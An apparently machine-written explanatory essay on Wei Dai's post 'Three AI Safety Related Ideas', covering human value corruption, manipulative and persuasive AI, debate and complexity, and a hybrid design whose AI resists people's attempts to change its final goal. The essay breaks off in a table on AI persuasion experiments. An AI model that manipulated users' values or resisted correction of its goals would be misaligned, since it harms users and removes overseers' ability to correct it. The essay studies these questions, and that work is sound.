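# Wei Dai's "Three AI Safety Related Ideas": human safety problems and differential progress

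## What the post says and the ideas it draws on

"Three AI Safety Related Ideas" is a short post by Wei Dai on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make powerful AI systems safe. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. He wrote Crypto++, a library of encryption code, and in 1998 proposed b-money, a design for electronic cash that the original bitcoin paper cites. He also took part in the mailing lists where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others discussed the future of AI.

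Dai published the post on 13 December 2018, according to GreaterWrong (2018), a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong. A health problem was making it hard for him to type for long, so he condensed three planned posts into one. Each idea gets about a paragraph and almost no examples, so readers need the comments, where Dai answered other researchers' questions, to understand what he meant. Three days later he published a companion piece, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, which discusses the worries behind the first two ideas in more detail. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists both with other posts of his on the same theme, such as *Morality is Scary*.

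### The three ideas

Dai's first idea is that "many AI safety problems are likely to have counterparts in humans." These human safety problems are ways in which people, given new power, options or arguments, may come to value or do things they would reject on careful reflection. Dai concludes that designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe and then argue, step by step, that an AI is safe because safe humans trained it or work alongside it. Before choosing a safety method, designers should also ask whether it makes human failings worse than another method would.

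Dai also sees an opportunity for AI to reduce human failings, either by taking over some power from "probably unsafe humans" or by helping people with the moral and philosophical reflection that he counts among their built-in safety mechanisms. A company could meet the obligation while ignoring the opportunity, by making a product that leaves its users' judgment no better or worse. When the AI researcher Rohin Shah drafted a summary of the post, Dai replied that the draft left out the obligation. He said that even an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what its user wants, could make human safety problems worse. Shah's published summary in the Alignment Newsletter therefore refers to "both an opportunity and an obligation".

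Dai's second idea is a hybrid approach to deciding whom an AI should ultimately serve. If actual people can go wrong, an AI's final goal might refer instead to idealized humans. These are real or simulated people imagined in safe conditions, free of manipulation, who meet new experiences only when they are ready. Simulating them would take too much computing power, so the AI would learn from actual humans in the meantime, as a means to that goal.

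Dai's third idea is that several ways of aligning AI will, as a side effect, speed up some kinds of intellectual work more than others, and that the kinds left behind, including philosophy, may be the ones that matter most for a good future. He was comparing aligned AI with a world that has no AI. An aligned AI might push progress in a worse direction than it would take in that world, even if the direction is better than the one an unaligned AI would push it in.

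The post gives no evidence for any of this. Dai calls the human counterparts "likely" and argues for them by analogy. In a later comment, Dai repeated the first idea and asked for research that would give "some empirical evidence as to how much of a problem it really is".

### The vocabulary

Dai wrote for readers who already knew the field's terms. Two of these terms describe how machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples, tend to fail. One is distributional shift, in which a system meets a kind of situation it did not learn from and may respond unreliably. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on Dai's idea, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. The page suggests that humans face a similar shift when nothing in their experience has prepared them for a situation, or more broadly because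 the modern world differs from the environment in which they evolved.

An adversarial example is an input that a person or program has found by searching for something that makes a system give a badly wrong answer. For example, a prankster might try one sticker after another on a stop sign until a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit sign, even though it looks much the same to a pedestrian. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of either weakness.

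A corrigible AI accepts correction from the people it serves and helps them stay in control of it. For example, a corrigible lawn-mowing robot would stop when its owner reached for the switch, and would tell the owner if it had been cutting the flowerbed. The post doesn't use the word "corrigible", but much of the discussion in the comments depends on the concept.

In the hybrid approach, Dai's example of an idealized human is a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and answer as that person would. Dai imagines the emulated person in a safe and supportive virtual setting, with other people for company. The AI's final goal could then refer to the reflective equilibrium of a group of such people. Philosophers use that phrase for the state in which someone's general principles and particular judgments agree, after each has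 been revised in light of the other. For example, a woman who believes that one must always keep promises might break a lunch date to drive a neighbour to hospital. She feels sure she did right, so she revises the principle to allow for emergencies. She reaches reflective equilibrium when no such conflicts remain and more thinking doesn't change her views.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well or badly. Two friends who argue about whether it is wrong to eat meat are doing philosophy. If they stop to ask what would count as a good argument, and how they would notice that they had made progress, they are doing metaphilosophy. In the comments on his post, Dai proposed that researchers work out what "doing philosophy" consists of and teach an AI to do it, so that the AI could find out for itself what is good. He took a similar view in a more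 recent comment, writing that a good future seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that identifies "the right way to reflect/deliberate about philosophical topics like values" and convinces everyone.

The commenters also take for granted a training method called iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* two months before the post. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to several copies of the current AI, and combining their answers. The AI then trains on the combined answers until it can produce them alone, which makes it a better helper for the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest variant, in which one person works with one model and the model learns to imitate the pair. The AI's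 answers are not scored against any outside standard. Christiano and colleagues note that the objective is instead implicit in how the person splits and recombines the questions, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. So the AI could learn the person's bad judgment along with the good. Their experiments could not test this, because they used five small computational tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and replaced the person with a hand-written program.

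### Differential intellectual progress

Dai's third idea draws on "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably fail, because there are many independent powers in the world and it is hard to monitor them all. But he thought people can affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors before biological weapons. As the EA Forum's *Differential progress* page notes, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole.

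Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended the idea from technology to thought in general. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress* quotes their definition, "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, they wanted work on the philosophical, scientific and technological problems of safety to progress faster than work on making AI more capable. Their definition describes a policy, but Dai is concerned with something that can happen with or without one. Differential intellectual progress therefore means here that some fields of thought progress faster than others, judged by whether the faster fields make the future safer.

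One reader of the post asked why people couldn't just tell an aligned AI to work on the right things. Dai answered with a hypothetical example in which nobody has invented nuclear weapons, and someone builds an aligned AI that is superb at designing them but only slightly better than humans at everything else. More than one nation can use the AI, and "aligned" means aligned to the user. The AI would bring the weapons closer even though everyone would prefer a world without them. It obeys its users, but its uneven abilities and their rivalry lead to harm.

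Dai's application of the idea is slightly at odds with Bostrom's original. *Existential Risks* includes superintelligence among the technologies to develop early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous gap between new weapons and defences against them, although Bostrom granted that it has dangers of its own. That recommendation depends on the advice improving along with the inventions, which Dai doubts.

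More recent writers still use the idea but find it harder to apply than the vaccine example suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists developing technologies "which favour protection, defence, and risk mitigation" as a grand challenge. It also warns that a military power might strike first if it expects its rivals to acquire the same new defences, and that peaceful inventions can do enormous harm at scale. For example, fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", the hope that fast progress on defences could make up for light regulation of AI, because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain.

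### The polynomial hierarchy and debate

Dai used the polynomial hierarchy, a scale from theoretical computer science, to describe which kinds of progress AI might favour. The hierarchy ranks computational problems by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" steps it takes to state what counts as a solution.

The bottom level contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, such as adding a column of figures. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call this class P.

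The next class up, NP, contains problems where a quick method can check a proposed answer, whether or not any quick method can find one. Sudoku is the usual example. Filling in a large grid may take a very long time, but checking the rows, columns and boxes of a completed grid is easy. If q is the puzzle and y is a filled-in grid, the puzzle has a solution when *there is a y such that (q, y) passes the check*.

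We can replace the puzzle with a game in which each side has one move left. The first player wants a move that wins whatever the opponent does: *there is a y such that, for every reply z, (q, y, z) passes the check*. Telling someone the winning move doesn't help them much, because they still have to check that no reply defeats it. They can go through thirty possible replies one by one, but if a move has many parts and each part doubles the number of possible replies, the list soon becomes too long for any computer. Adding a third step gives "there is a y such that for every z there is a w", the form of a chess problem that asks for mate in two.

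The hierarchy contains every problem that can be expressed with some fixed number of such steps. Most computer scientists believe it leaves out problems where the number of steps has to grow with the size of the question, such as deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go on a board of any size. Those problems belong to a larger class called PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

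The link to AI safety comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who rewards whichever one gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the debaters are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full list of destinations and their merits, and has to trust that each debater chose the strongest move available. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as a matter for experiment.

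Each turn of a debate corresponds to one step of the hierarchy. Alice looks for a statement that will make the judge say yes, and Bob looks for a reply that will make the judge say no. If both play perfectly, Alice wins a two-turn debate exactly when there is a statement that survives every reply. The judge does not have to examine all the replies, because Bob has already searched them for the most damaging one. Irving and colleagues match the lower steps to existing ways of training AI as well:

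| Steps | What counts as a solution | Example | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a quick computation gives it | adding figures | the AI imitates human answers |
| 1 | there is a y that passes the check | a completed sudoku | the AI proposes, a human judges |
| 2 | there is a y such that every z passes the check | a move that beats every reply | debate with two turns |
| n | n alternating steps | mate in two (n = 3) | debate with n turns |
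| grows with the question | no fixed number of steps | turn-limited Go | debate of variable length |

*AI safety via debate* proves that, with perfect debaters and a judge capable only of quick checks, debates of variable length can settle any problem in PSPACE. People and trained networks are far from meeting those conditions, and the paper calls its complexity arguments "analogies only". In its one small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Theoretical work has continued with papers in 2023 and 2025 and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

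Dai's use of the hierarchy is looser still. He wrote that several approaches to alignment will speed up progress "analogous to" solving problems low in the hierarchy, but did not name the approaches. On the scheme in the table, the obvious candidate is training in which a human judges finished answers, which is one step up. Debate would reach higher if it worked as its inventors hope. Dai does not prove where philosophy belongs. Strictly, it has no place in the hierarchy until someone supplies the quick check that each step relies on, and no such check exists for a theory of ethics, though checking a sudoku is trivial. Dai allowed for this, writing that philosophical progress might be high in the hierarchy or outside it, or that people might just not know how to express it as problems low in the hierarchy. The last possibility would be enough to support his worry.

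## Wei Dai's case that people can be unsafe in the way AI systems are

Dai suggests thinking of a human being as a kind of machine intelligence. Parts of the mind learn from experience much as machine-learning systems do, and evolution produced them without foresight. Because they learned from a narrow range of situations, they may fail outside it in the same ways, through distributional shift or adversarial examples. Powerful AI will put people in situations far outside that range, where their values may give nearly random answers. A person who acts on those answers, or an AI that obeys that person, could do great damage without meaning to.

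Dai illustrated this with a computer game. A player on a very powerful machine finds that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch it off? Does it help to save the game first, if the player never plans to resume it? Does it matter if the same creatures are living the same lives in other copies of the game? People have strong feelings about killing, but no experience with victims who can be saved to disk. Dai noted that leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because if switching it off is right, the player is wasting resources that could create more value elsewhere.

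Dai was answering a commenter who trusted gut instinct more than reflection. The commenter imagined someone whose grand theory of society calls for killing a class of people to bring about a golden age, but who feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but didn't think instinct could replace it in a case like the game. He came to see instinct and explicit reasoning as safety checks on each other.

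A ready-made rule may not help much. One reader tried to decide what the player may do by applying a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experience because it deprives everyone else of them. On that view, the player may stop the game after saving it, as long as there is some chance of resuming. Dai replied with an example of two isolated computers, each home to one creature. One creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. It never had access to the other's experiences, so it loses nothing by destroying them, and the principle seems to permit this. The reader answered that the principle wasn't meant for every imaginable case.

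### From rare bugs to a small safe region

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of iterated amplification, accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, but asked what the analogy with machine learning added. Dai answered that it had changed his own view. He had thought that people probably have something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now thought that they "probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" and behave badly outside it.

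If people have rare bugs, designers can list the dangerous cases and keep users away from them. But if people are sensible only in a small range of situations, almost any large change in how they live could take them outside it, and nobody knows where its limits are. Dai concluded that designers should trust people much less and expect the problem to be much harder. Christiano hadn't stressed the parallel with security flaws in machine learning because he thought the details of the human problem and its remedies were quite different.

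Shah found the analogy weaker than it seems. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and don't know, so they should be able to notice when something is wrong. Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgments to fail badly outside present conditions, but wasn't convinced that careful ones would. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to ones it learned from.

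Dai replied that a wrong but extremely persuasive argument is an adversarial example for explicit reasoning. Instinct and reasoning can also err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases of people exploiting such weaknesses in others. He thought that instinct and reasoning often protect people against human persuaders but doubted that they would protect against something that searches much harder for weaknesses. Shah agreed on balance that extremely persuasive wrong arguments probably exist, but found the case less clear than with machines. Shah also recalled hearing that an adversarial example that fools one neural network tends to fool others built differently, so combining several networks gives little protection. This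 is a reason not to count on instinct and reasoning to catch each other's mistakes, though they may differ more than two neural networks do.

Neither side had much evidence about values. The good record of explicit reasoning is mostly about facts, where mistakes become apparent, as when a badly designed bridge falls down. A society that reasons its way to a bad value may not find out for centuries. Dai's example of cults shows that clever persuaders can lead some people far astray, but most people who meet a recruiter don't join. This fits the older picture of occasional bugs about as well as it fits Dai's picture of a small safe region. Dai later asked for empirical work on the size of the problem, which would decide between the two pictures.

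Dai was puzzled that he seemed to be the first to publicise such an obvious parallel. Shah had been applying distributional shift to many things, including human values, since about May 2018. Shah's colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had discussed whether people have adversarial examples, though usually in vision. Another commenter said many of the separate worries, such as stimuli more tempting than anything in nature, were familiar, but people rarely described them as machine-learning problems in humans. The commenter thought this description would let researchers go through the known faults of learning systems and check whether people have them too.

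### Corruption by accident and on purpose

Dai's companion post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, describes how AI might take people out of their safe region. Dai's main concern there is value corruption, a change in someone's values that they would not endorse after good reflection.

An AI that obeys its user could cause this by accident. It might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up. It might offer them options that some part of their motivation can't resist, such as far stronger versions of today's video games and social media. When a user asks for help with a moral question, it might sincerely try to help but give an argument that is wrong and overwhelmingly persuasive.

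Even trying to find out what people want can do harm. Suppose an AI invents ten thousand new ways for a lonely man to spend his evenings, predicts how much he would like each, and offers him the top one. His preferences are fairly reliable for the kinds of evening he already knows. But a few of the new ones will score very highly because they exploit a weakness in him, and picking the highest score will tend to select those. The AI has in effect searched for an adversarial example, though nobody intended it to.

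Dai thought that even the obvious remedy, having the AI ask before it acts, could be unsafe because the question itself might do harm. The AI might need to break a large decision into smaller questions that the person can handle, then work out from the answers what the person would say about the whole. If it does this badly, it may corrupt the person or draw the wrong conclusion. If it is too cautious to ask, it may get stuck or make a series of poor choices that only look safe. Dai granted that new addictions would appear without AI, but he expected AI to make things worse by speeding up such inventions more than people's understanding of how to live with them.

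One commenter thought that a superintelligent AI would foresee these problems and take care not to corrupt a user who disliked corruption. Dai answered that many users won't have thought about the problem or won't care, and that under some alignment schemes their AIs would care no more than they do. He wasn't sure he could protect even himself, since an AI might corrupt him despite trying hard not to.

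Other people's AIs could also corrupt someone's values on purpose. Dai expected a world with many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned to rival owners. Anyone who would gain from changing other people's values would have a strong incentive to try, even if those people lost more than the manipulator gained.

Dai saw an asymmetry between manipulating people and protecting them from manipulation. Suppose a developer wants a town to support a new casino. The developer's AI can send out thousands of different messages and learn from how many residents change their minds after each. An AI that defends a resident has no comparable measure to learn from. It has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody has said exactly how they differ. A true warning about gambling debts and a false rumour about the casino's opponents may both frighten the resident and change their vote. The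 resident could refuse all outside contact, even with neighbours, who might be repeating what an AI told them. But people need other people's arguments and experience to develop morally, so Dai thought that isolation would do too much harm.

A second asymmetry is that some people can protect themselves from manipulation more easily than others. Dai imagined people who want only to make technology as advanced as possible, or to increase the glory of their god. Because they see no need for further moral development, they can tell their AIs to block any message that might change their values. Someone who is unsure what is right can't do this, because one of the blocked messages might be correct, so the people most willing to learn are the easiest to manipulate. The incentive to manipulate others isn't limited to people with bad intentions. Dai admitted that he might himself be willing to manipulate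 people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him.

This second advantage may be smaller than Dai suggests. Even a person with one fixed aim needs facts to pursue it, and facts often come mixed with persuasion. If no AI can reliably separate the two, the zealot also has to choose between missing information and risking being swayed, though he has less to lose by choosing isolation.

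Shah asked why Dai worried about corruption in particular, when competing AIs could do harm in many ways, such as an arms race. Dai replied that AIs might become very good at cooperating, perhaps even merging in a way that each side could verify, and that this could solve the general problem. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how strong each side was beforehand, and in a contest over values, the side with simple values would be stronger. In his *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018), Shah called this plausible but was not confident either way.

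### Can values be wrong by their own standard?

This argument assumes that corruption is different from mere change. In *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Shah expects and wants some change, since people's stated preferences should shift as they learn more. Another commenter pointed out that ethical systems disagree about which changes are corruption and which are improvement. For example, when a woman leaves the strict religion she grew up in, her parents may think the world has corrupted her, while she may think she finally sees clearly.

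One commenter asked Dai how a person's values could be wrong. A classifier is wrong when its answer differs from the truth or from what people would say, but a person's values are what an aligned AI is meant to match, so it is hard to see what could show them to be wrong. Dai had no formal answer. His intuition was that values make sense only in a small region, and that it would be odd to treat random output from outside that region as what someone really wants.

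The commenter objected that every basic value is arbitrary, because if a reason supports it, that reason is the more basic value. The commenter also argued that a person who met two utterly alien situations would probably be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random.

Dai's reply to the first was that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one produced by a cosmic ray striking the brain. A random response to a strange situation seems more like the value produced by the cosmic ray. Philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the less arbitrary values to new cases, or whether an objective morality exists and what it requires.

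Dai partly conceded the point about indifference. He now thought that people apply their values to mental pictures of the world, so they can't judge a situation too strange to picture. But people can also form false pictures, even of familiar situations. He suggested that many ineffective charities succeed because they fool the part of the brain that estimates how much good an action does. Dai's worry is more serious in these cases, because a donor with a vivid but false picture acts confidently, while someone who can't form a picture can stop and wait.

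Another commenter posed a dilemma. If people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire, nobody can solve the problem, because a solution would have to identify those situations. If people can identify them, as they do when they recognise an addiction to social media, then their complete values never misfire, and an AI that models people accurately will be immune as well.

Dai's replies about arbitrary values don't settle this, but a comment he made to Shah helps. He thought explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though it would often be wrong in the short or medium run. Even then, it might work only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. So people can make mistakes that they recognise only after acting. A gambler may even know at breakfast that he'll regret going to the casino,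 and still go. An AI with an accurate model of him would represent both the craving and the regret, but it would need some other basis for deciding which to serve.

The other half of the dilemma is harder to resolve. If a false argument corrupts both what a woman wants and how she reflects, she will endorse the change whenever she thinks about it. Calling her corrupted requires a standard of good reflection that doesn't depend on her present habits of thought. Dai hoped that metaphilosophy could supply such a standard, but he did not have one.

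### A goal that refers to idealized people

Dai's hybrid approach is meant to produce an AI that could keep pursuing its intended goal even if everyone around it became corrupted. The AI's final goal refers to idealized humans, and its designers give it a hint that it can serve that goal by learning from actual people, for example by imitating them or inferring their values. Once it is powerful enough, it can stop relying on actual people and work out its aims directly from the final goal. Dai said a hint from another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, led him to the idea.

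Suppose an AI asks people whether it should make a newly invented drug that abolishes grief, and they say yes. Twenty years later, everyone takes the drug and praises it. An AI whose goal was to satisfy actual people would count the praise as success. In the hybrid approach, the praise is only evidence of what the idealized people would say, and it may be poor evidence because the drug has changed the people giving it. When the AI can consult the idealized people, they might object to the drug because they think people ought to feel pain when they lose a friend.

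*Alignment Newsletter 38* describes a different idea, an AI that keeps re-estimating people's preferences as their surroundings change those preferences. Shah considered it promising, although nobody yet knew how to make it work. Such an AI would adapt well when people grew wiser, but without a further safeguard it would adapt just as readily when their values were corrupted.

Dai wanted the hybrid AI to guard from the start against people becoming corrupted. In Shah's draft summary, the AI would set aside actual people's values once those values met unfamiliar situations and began to contradict each other. Dai objected that they could all become corrupted in the same direction, leaving no disagreement for the AI to notice. Dai wrote that the AI should start estimating the idealized people's views as soon as it can. Meanwhile, it should assume that actual people might become corrupt at any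 time without its knowledge, and protect itself from them, in particular by resisting any attempt of theirs to change its final goal.

A serious drawback of the hybrid design is that it gives up corrigibility, which researchers value partly because they expect to make mistakes. If the designers describe the idealized people badly, the AI will resist their attempts to correct the description. Dai's proposal doesn't explain how the AI would distinguish a corrupted operator from an honest engineer who has found an error.

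Christiano saw less of a conflict. He said an AI can be corrigible by anyone, and if actual people are a poor choice, it could accept correction from idealized ones. Dai thought this might be worth pursuing and asked whether iterated amplification could produce such an AI. But he still saw some tension, because idealized people aren't perfectly safe either, and because corrigibility might make it harder for AIs to be transparent to each other and so to cooperate. In practice, idealized people also can't correct the AI until it can work out what they would say, which is after it makes its early mistakes.

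Another commenter described an AI that starts out corrigible and gradually becomes an agent with its own goal as it learns what that goal should be. This would give engineers time to fix a badly stated goal, but it would also bring back the danger Dai was trying to remove, since the people guiding the AI early on might already be corrupted.

Shah raised a different objection, that people living through a situation often judge it better than people thinking about it from somewhere safe. Shah's example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who said that waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known it was very unpleasant, but the experience taught him something the description hadn't. Shah also mentioned the worry that charities can be paternalistic. If distributional shift makes actual people unreliable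 in a strange new world, it should also make idealized people in a comfortable virtual world unreliable when they judge the strange one.

Christiano and Dai both answered that idealized people can have any experience they think would improve their judgment. They could choose to be waterboarded, once they had found a safe way to do it. Unlike actual people, they would never have to face something strange before they were ready. Dai didn't insist that they learn through experience. They could first decide whether experience or deliberation was the better guide, and then act on that decision. Shah, who had thought idealization was meant to avoid such experiences altogether, withdrew the objection. It still appears, without the withdrawal, in the newsletter Shah sent out on 17 December 2018.

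Part of the problem remains in another form. Christiano noted that idealized people might favour themselves over the actual people they are supposed to guide, a point he credited to Dai. Shah connected this with the waterboarding case, where an idealized person might refuse to be waterboarded even though the experience would matter for deciding what to do for everyone else. Christiano also relayed Vladimir Slepnev's point that idealized people might conclude that they were probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result.

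Another commenter questioned whether idealized people are better than real ones. In practice they might be rough predictions of how someone would behave, or emulations that stay sane for only an hour. On their own, they would be worse judges than the people they were modelled on. They would do well only because of their surroundings and because an AI can use them when no real person is available. Shah agreed. The commenter was hopeful that, in good enough surroundings, rough models could build more accurate ones, so that the early errors wouldn't affect the result. The result would then depend mostly on the choice of surroundings. A real human, with the weaknesses Dai describes, will have to decide what counts as safe, supportive and free of manipulation before the AI starts work.

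## The case for aligning AI with its users first

Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano agreed with Dai that people can be unsafe. They disagreed with him mostly about what to work on first. Christiano was working on intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what its user wants, and he expected AIs to do most of the work on human failings in the long run. Shah thought that researchers who hope to improve safety step by step, as AI becomes more capable, can leave human failings for later.

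### Instinct as the safeguard

The commenter who imagined a grand theory that calls for mass killing described reflection itself as "divergent and unsafe". If so, an AI that carries moral reasoning further than any person has could be more dangerous than one that respects its users' revulsion.

Some of the questions Dai asked in reply, about the computer game with seemingly sentient creatures, have no everyday counterpart. If two identical sets of creatures are running on one computer, may the player delete one set? If the player can't save the creatures but could recreate them exactly from a stored number, does that make it acceptable to switch them off? In the basic case, Dai reasoned that switching off the game is probably acceptable only if the creatures have more bad experiences than good ones ahead of them and their value to others doesn't outweigh this, though he was really unsure.

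The two examples conflict less than they seem to. Killing a class of people is a familiar act, even when the theory behind it is strange, and people have strong and fairly reliable feelings about it. But a player may feel nothing while deleting a file that contains creatures, because the act is unfamiliar. So an AI could treat its users' revulsion as a reason to stop without treating their calm as permission to continue. This is consistent with Dai's later view that instinct and reasoning act as checks on each other.

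### Training the supervisors

Shah doubted that anyone could build an AI that avoids human failings by working out ethics for itself. People have tried for thousands of years to establish what is good, without much consensus, and the AI would have to do better on its first try without human feedback. Shah expected AI to become better than people at philosophy eventually, but thought it would be very hard for designers to write a program and know in advance that it would get the answer right.

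Dai replied that thousands of years of human thought is a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could do, so the poor record so far is weak evidence of how hard further progress would be. He also had written only that AI might "address" human safety problems, not that it would solve them completely. But he was pessimistic because he expected someone to build an unsafe AI before researchers could work these ideas out.

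Shah's alternative was to train the people who supervise AI until they no longer have these problems. Each AI would have one or more highly trained supervisors, who would be more cautious than most people and humbler about their moral views. They wouldn't have to approve requests one by one, because the AI would learn their way of thinking. If a customer asked for a cheap kit for editing genes at home, the AI would consider whether people were ready for it. This works only if the supervisors would have made a similar decision if asked.

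Dai asked whether these AIs and their supervisors would also have to act as a "cabal" that stops anyone from running an AI without the same training. Shah said they probably would, but hadn't thought about it much. Dai then objected that such a position carries a high risk of corrupting the people who hold it, and that it would be hard to devise training that reliably prevents this. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled out the idea.

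Distributional shift makes Dai's objection stronger. Supervisors would learn caution in a course, where mistakes have minor consequences for them, and then help decide which technologies everyone else may have. Good behaviour in the course is weak evidence about how they would behave with that power. One remedy is for the AI to stop learning from its supervisors once their training is complete, so that it isn't affected if they are corrupted later. But then they couldn't correct anything it had learned wrongly, and Dai's hybrid approach has the same problem.

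In issue 37 of his newsletter, Shah wrote that Dai had described real and neglected problems, but that he disagreed with Dai about how to solve them. He repeated his hope of training supervisors. He also asked why Dai had singled out value corruption from the other harms that competing AIs might do. He preferred to avoid competition between AIs altogether, though he admitted that this seemed very hard.

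Dai had already answered that question in a comment, but Shah hadn't read it before sending the issue. A week later, Shah reported Dai's answer about cooperation between AIs in issue 38 and left the rest of his own opinion unchanged.

### The trainer and the user

Christiano thought the discussion was conflating two roles that people play in iterated amplification, the trainer and the user. Trainers show the AI how to reason helpfully and accept correction. The method needs them because nobody can yet specify such reasoning exactly. Christiano thought a good enough mathematical theory of intelligent agents, of the kind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was working on, could remove that need. Users are the people the finished AI helps to get what they "really" want, which it has to learn from them.

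He usually pictured the trainer as a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains a system to answer questions, including what an agent should do to be corrigible to a customer called Alice. Alice's agent then acts on the answers.

Dai had understood Christiano's earlier writing to assume that the same person trains and uses the AI, and he asked what changes when the trainer and user are different. He pointed out that the company's AI would refuse if Alice asked for its source code or for help breaking into a bank. It would be corrigible to her only as far as company policy allowed, and Dai wondered whether "corrigible" was still the right word. Christiano had already granted that the agent would probably be imperfectly corrigible because the engineers' motives are imperfect. A trainer's failings can therefore affect the user even when the method works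 as intended.

Christiano agreed that intent alignment requires dealing with the trainer's safety problems. Developers can train the trainers to make fewer mistakes, but most human failings can't be removed, so developers also need a method that tolerates the remaining mistakes. Highly trained supervisors can't replace users, though, because the AI is meant to help users. Shah replied that he had been talking only about trainers. Shah's proposal therefore leaves users just as corruptible, except where the AI has learned enough caution from its trainers to protect them.

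To protect users, Christiano suggested several other kinds of work:

- Researchers could study what it means to deliberate well, which pressures corrupt people's values, and how to avoid them. Both people and AIs could use the results.
- Developers could make AIs better at helping people clarify what they want. Christiano thought that faster progress here than elsewhere "could be a huge win".
- Companies and governments could change institutions, policies and default settings. Defaults might matter most for people who have no firm view on how their own preferences should change. A video service could, for example, stop after each episode unless the viewer asks for another.
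- Very wise people could gain more influence, by acquiring resources or earning others' trust. Dai's worry about supervisors applies here too, since influence might corrupt them.

Another commenter thought trainers could go further and teach the AI that "help users get what they really want" includes protecting users from their own failings. Iterated amplification would then solve most of what Dai's first two ideas ask of AI, apart from any harm done before the AI could act. Christiano had raised the same concern about early harm. He expected AI systems to eventually do most of the thinking about value corruption, but a lot of damage could happen first if developers released AIs that were much better at manipulating people than at helping them clarify their values.

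Christiano described his remaining difference with Dai as "a mild quantitative disagreement". He compared problems by multiplying each one's importance by the progress that extra work on it would bring. So he could think value corruption very important and still work on intent alignment, if another year of effort would achieve more there. When he wrote that there wasn't much doubt about what he should work on, Dai was puzzled, because if people like Christiano shouldn't work on value corruption, hardly anyone qualified would be left. Christiano explained that his reason was personal. He was one of the main people developing a particular approach to intent alignment, and he had built up intuitions about it that would be hard to pass on.

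Dai could accept leaving a problem for later, but he thought researchers should at least acknowledge publicly that it exists and that somebody will have to solve it. Shah answered that people who agree with a post usually say nothing, and guessed that most researchers would say in private that the problem was plausible enough to think about. Dai has since become more doubtful that there will be time to solve such problems later. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he wrote that early safety researchers made a clear mistake by not stressing that alignment may be impossible to solve in time without a long pause in AI development. He thinks that without a pause of perhaps several decades, at least one serious risk other than an AI takeover will probably remain unacceptably high.

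### How easily AI changes people's minds

Christiano's order of work is safer if people's values are hard to shift, because less can go wrong before AIs can help with the problem. In 2018 neither he nor Dai had measurements of how well AI persuades people, but several large experiments have since measured it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

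The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

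| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
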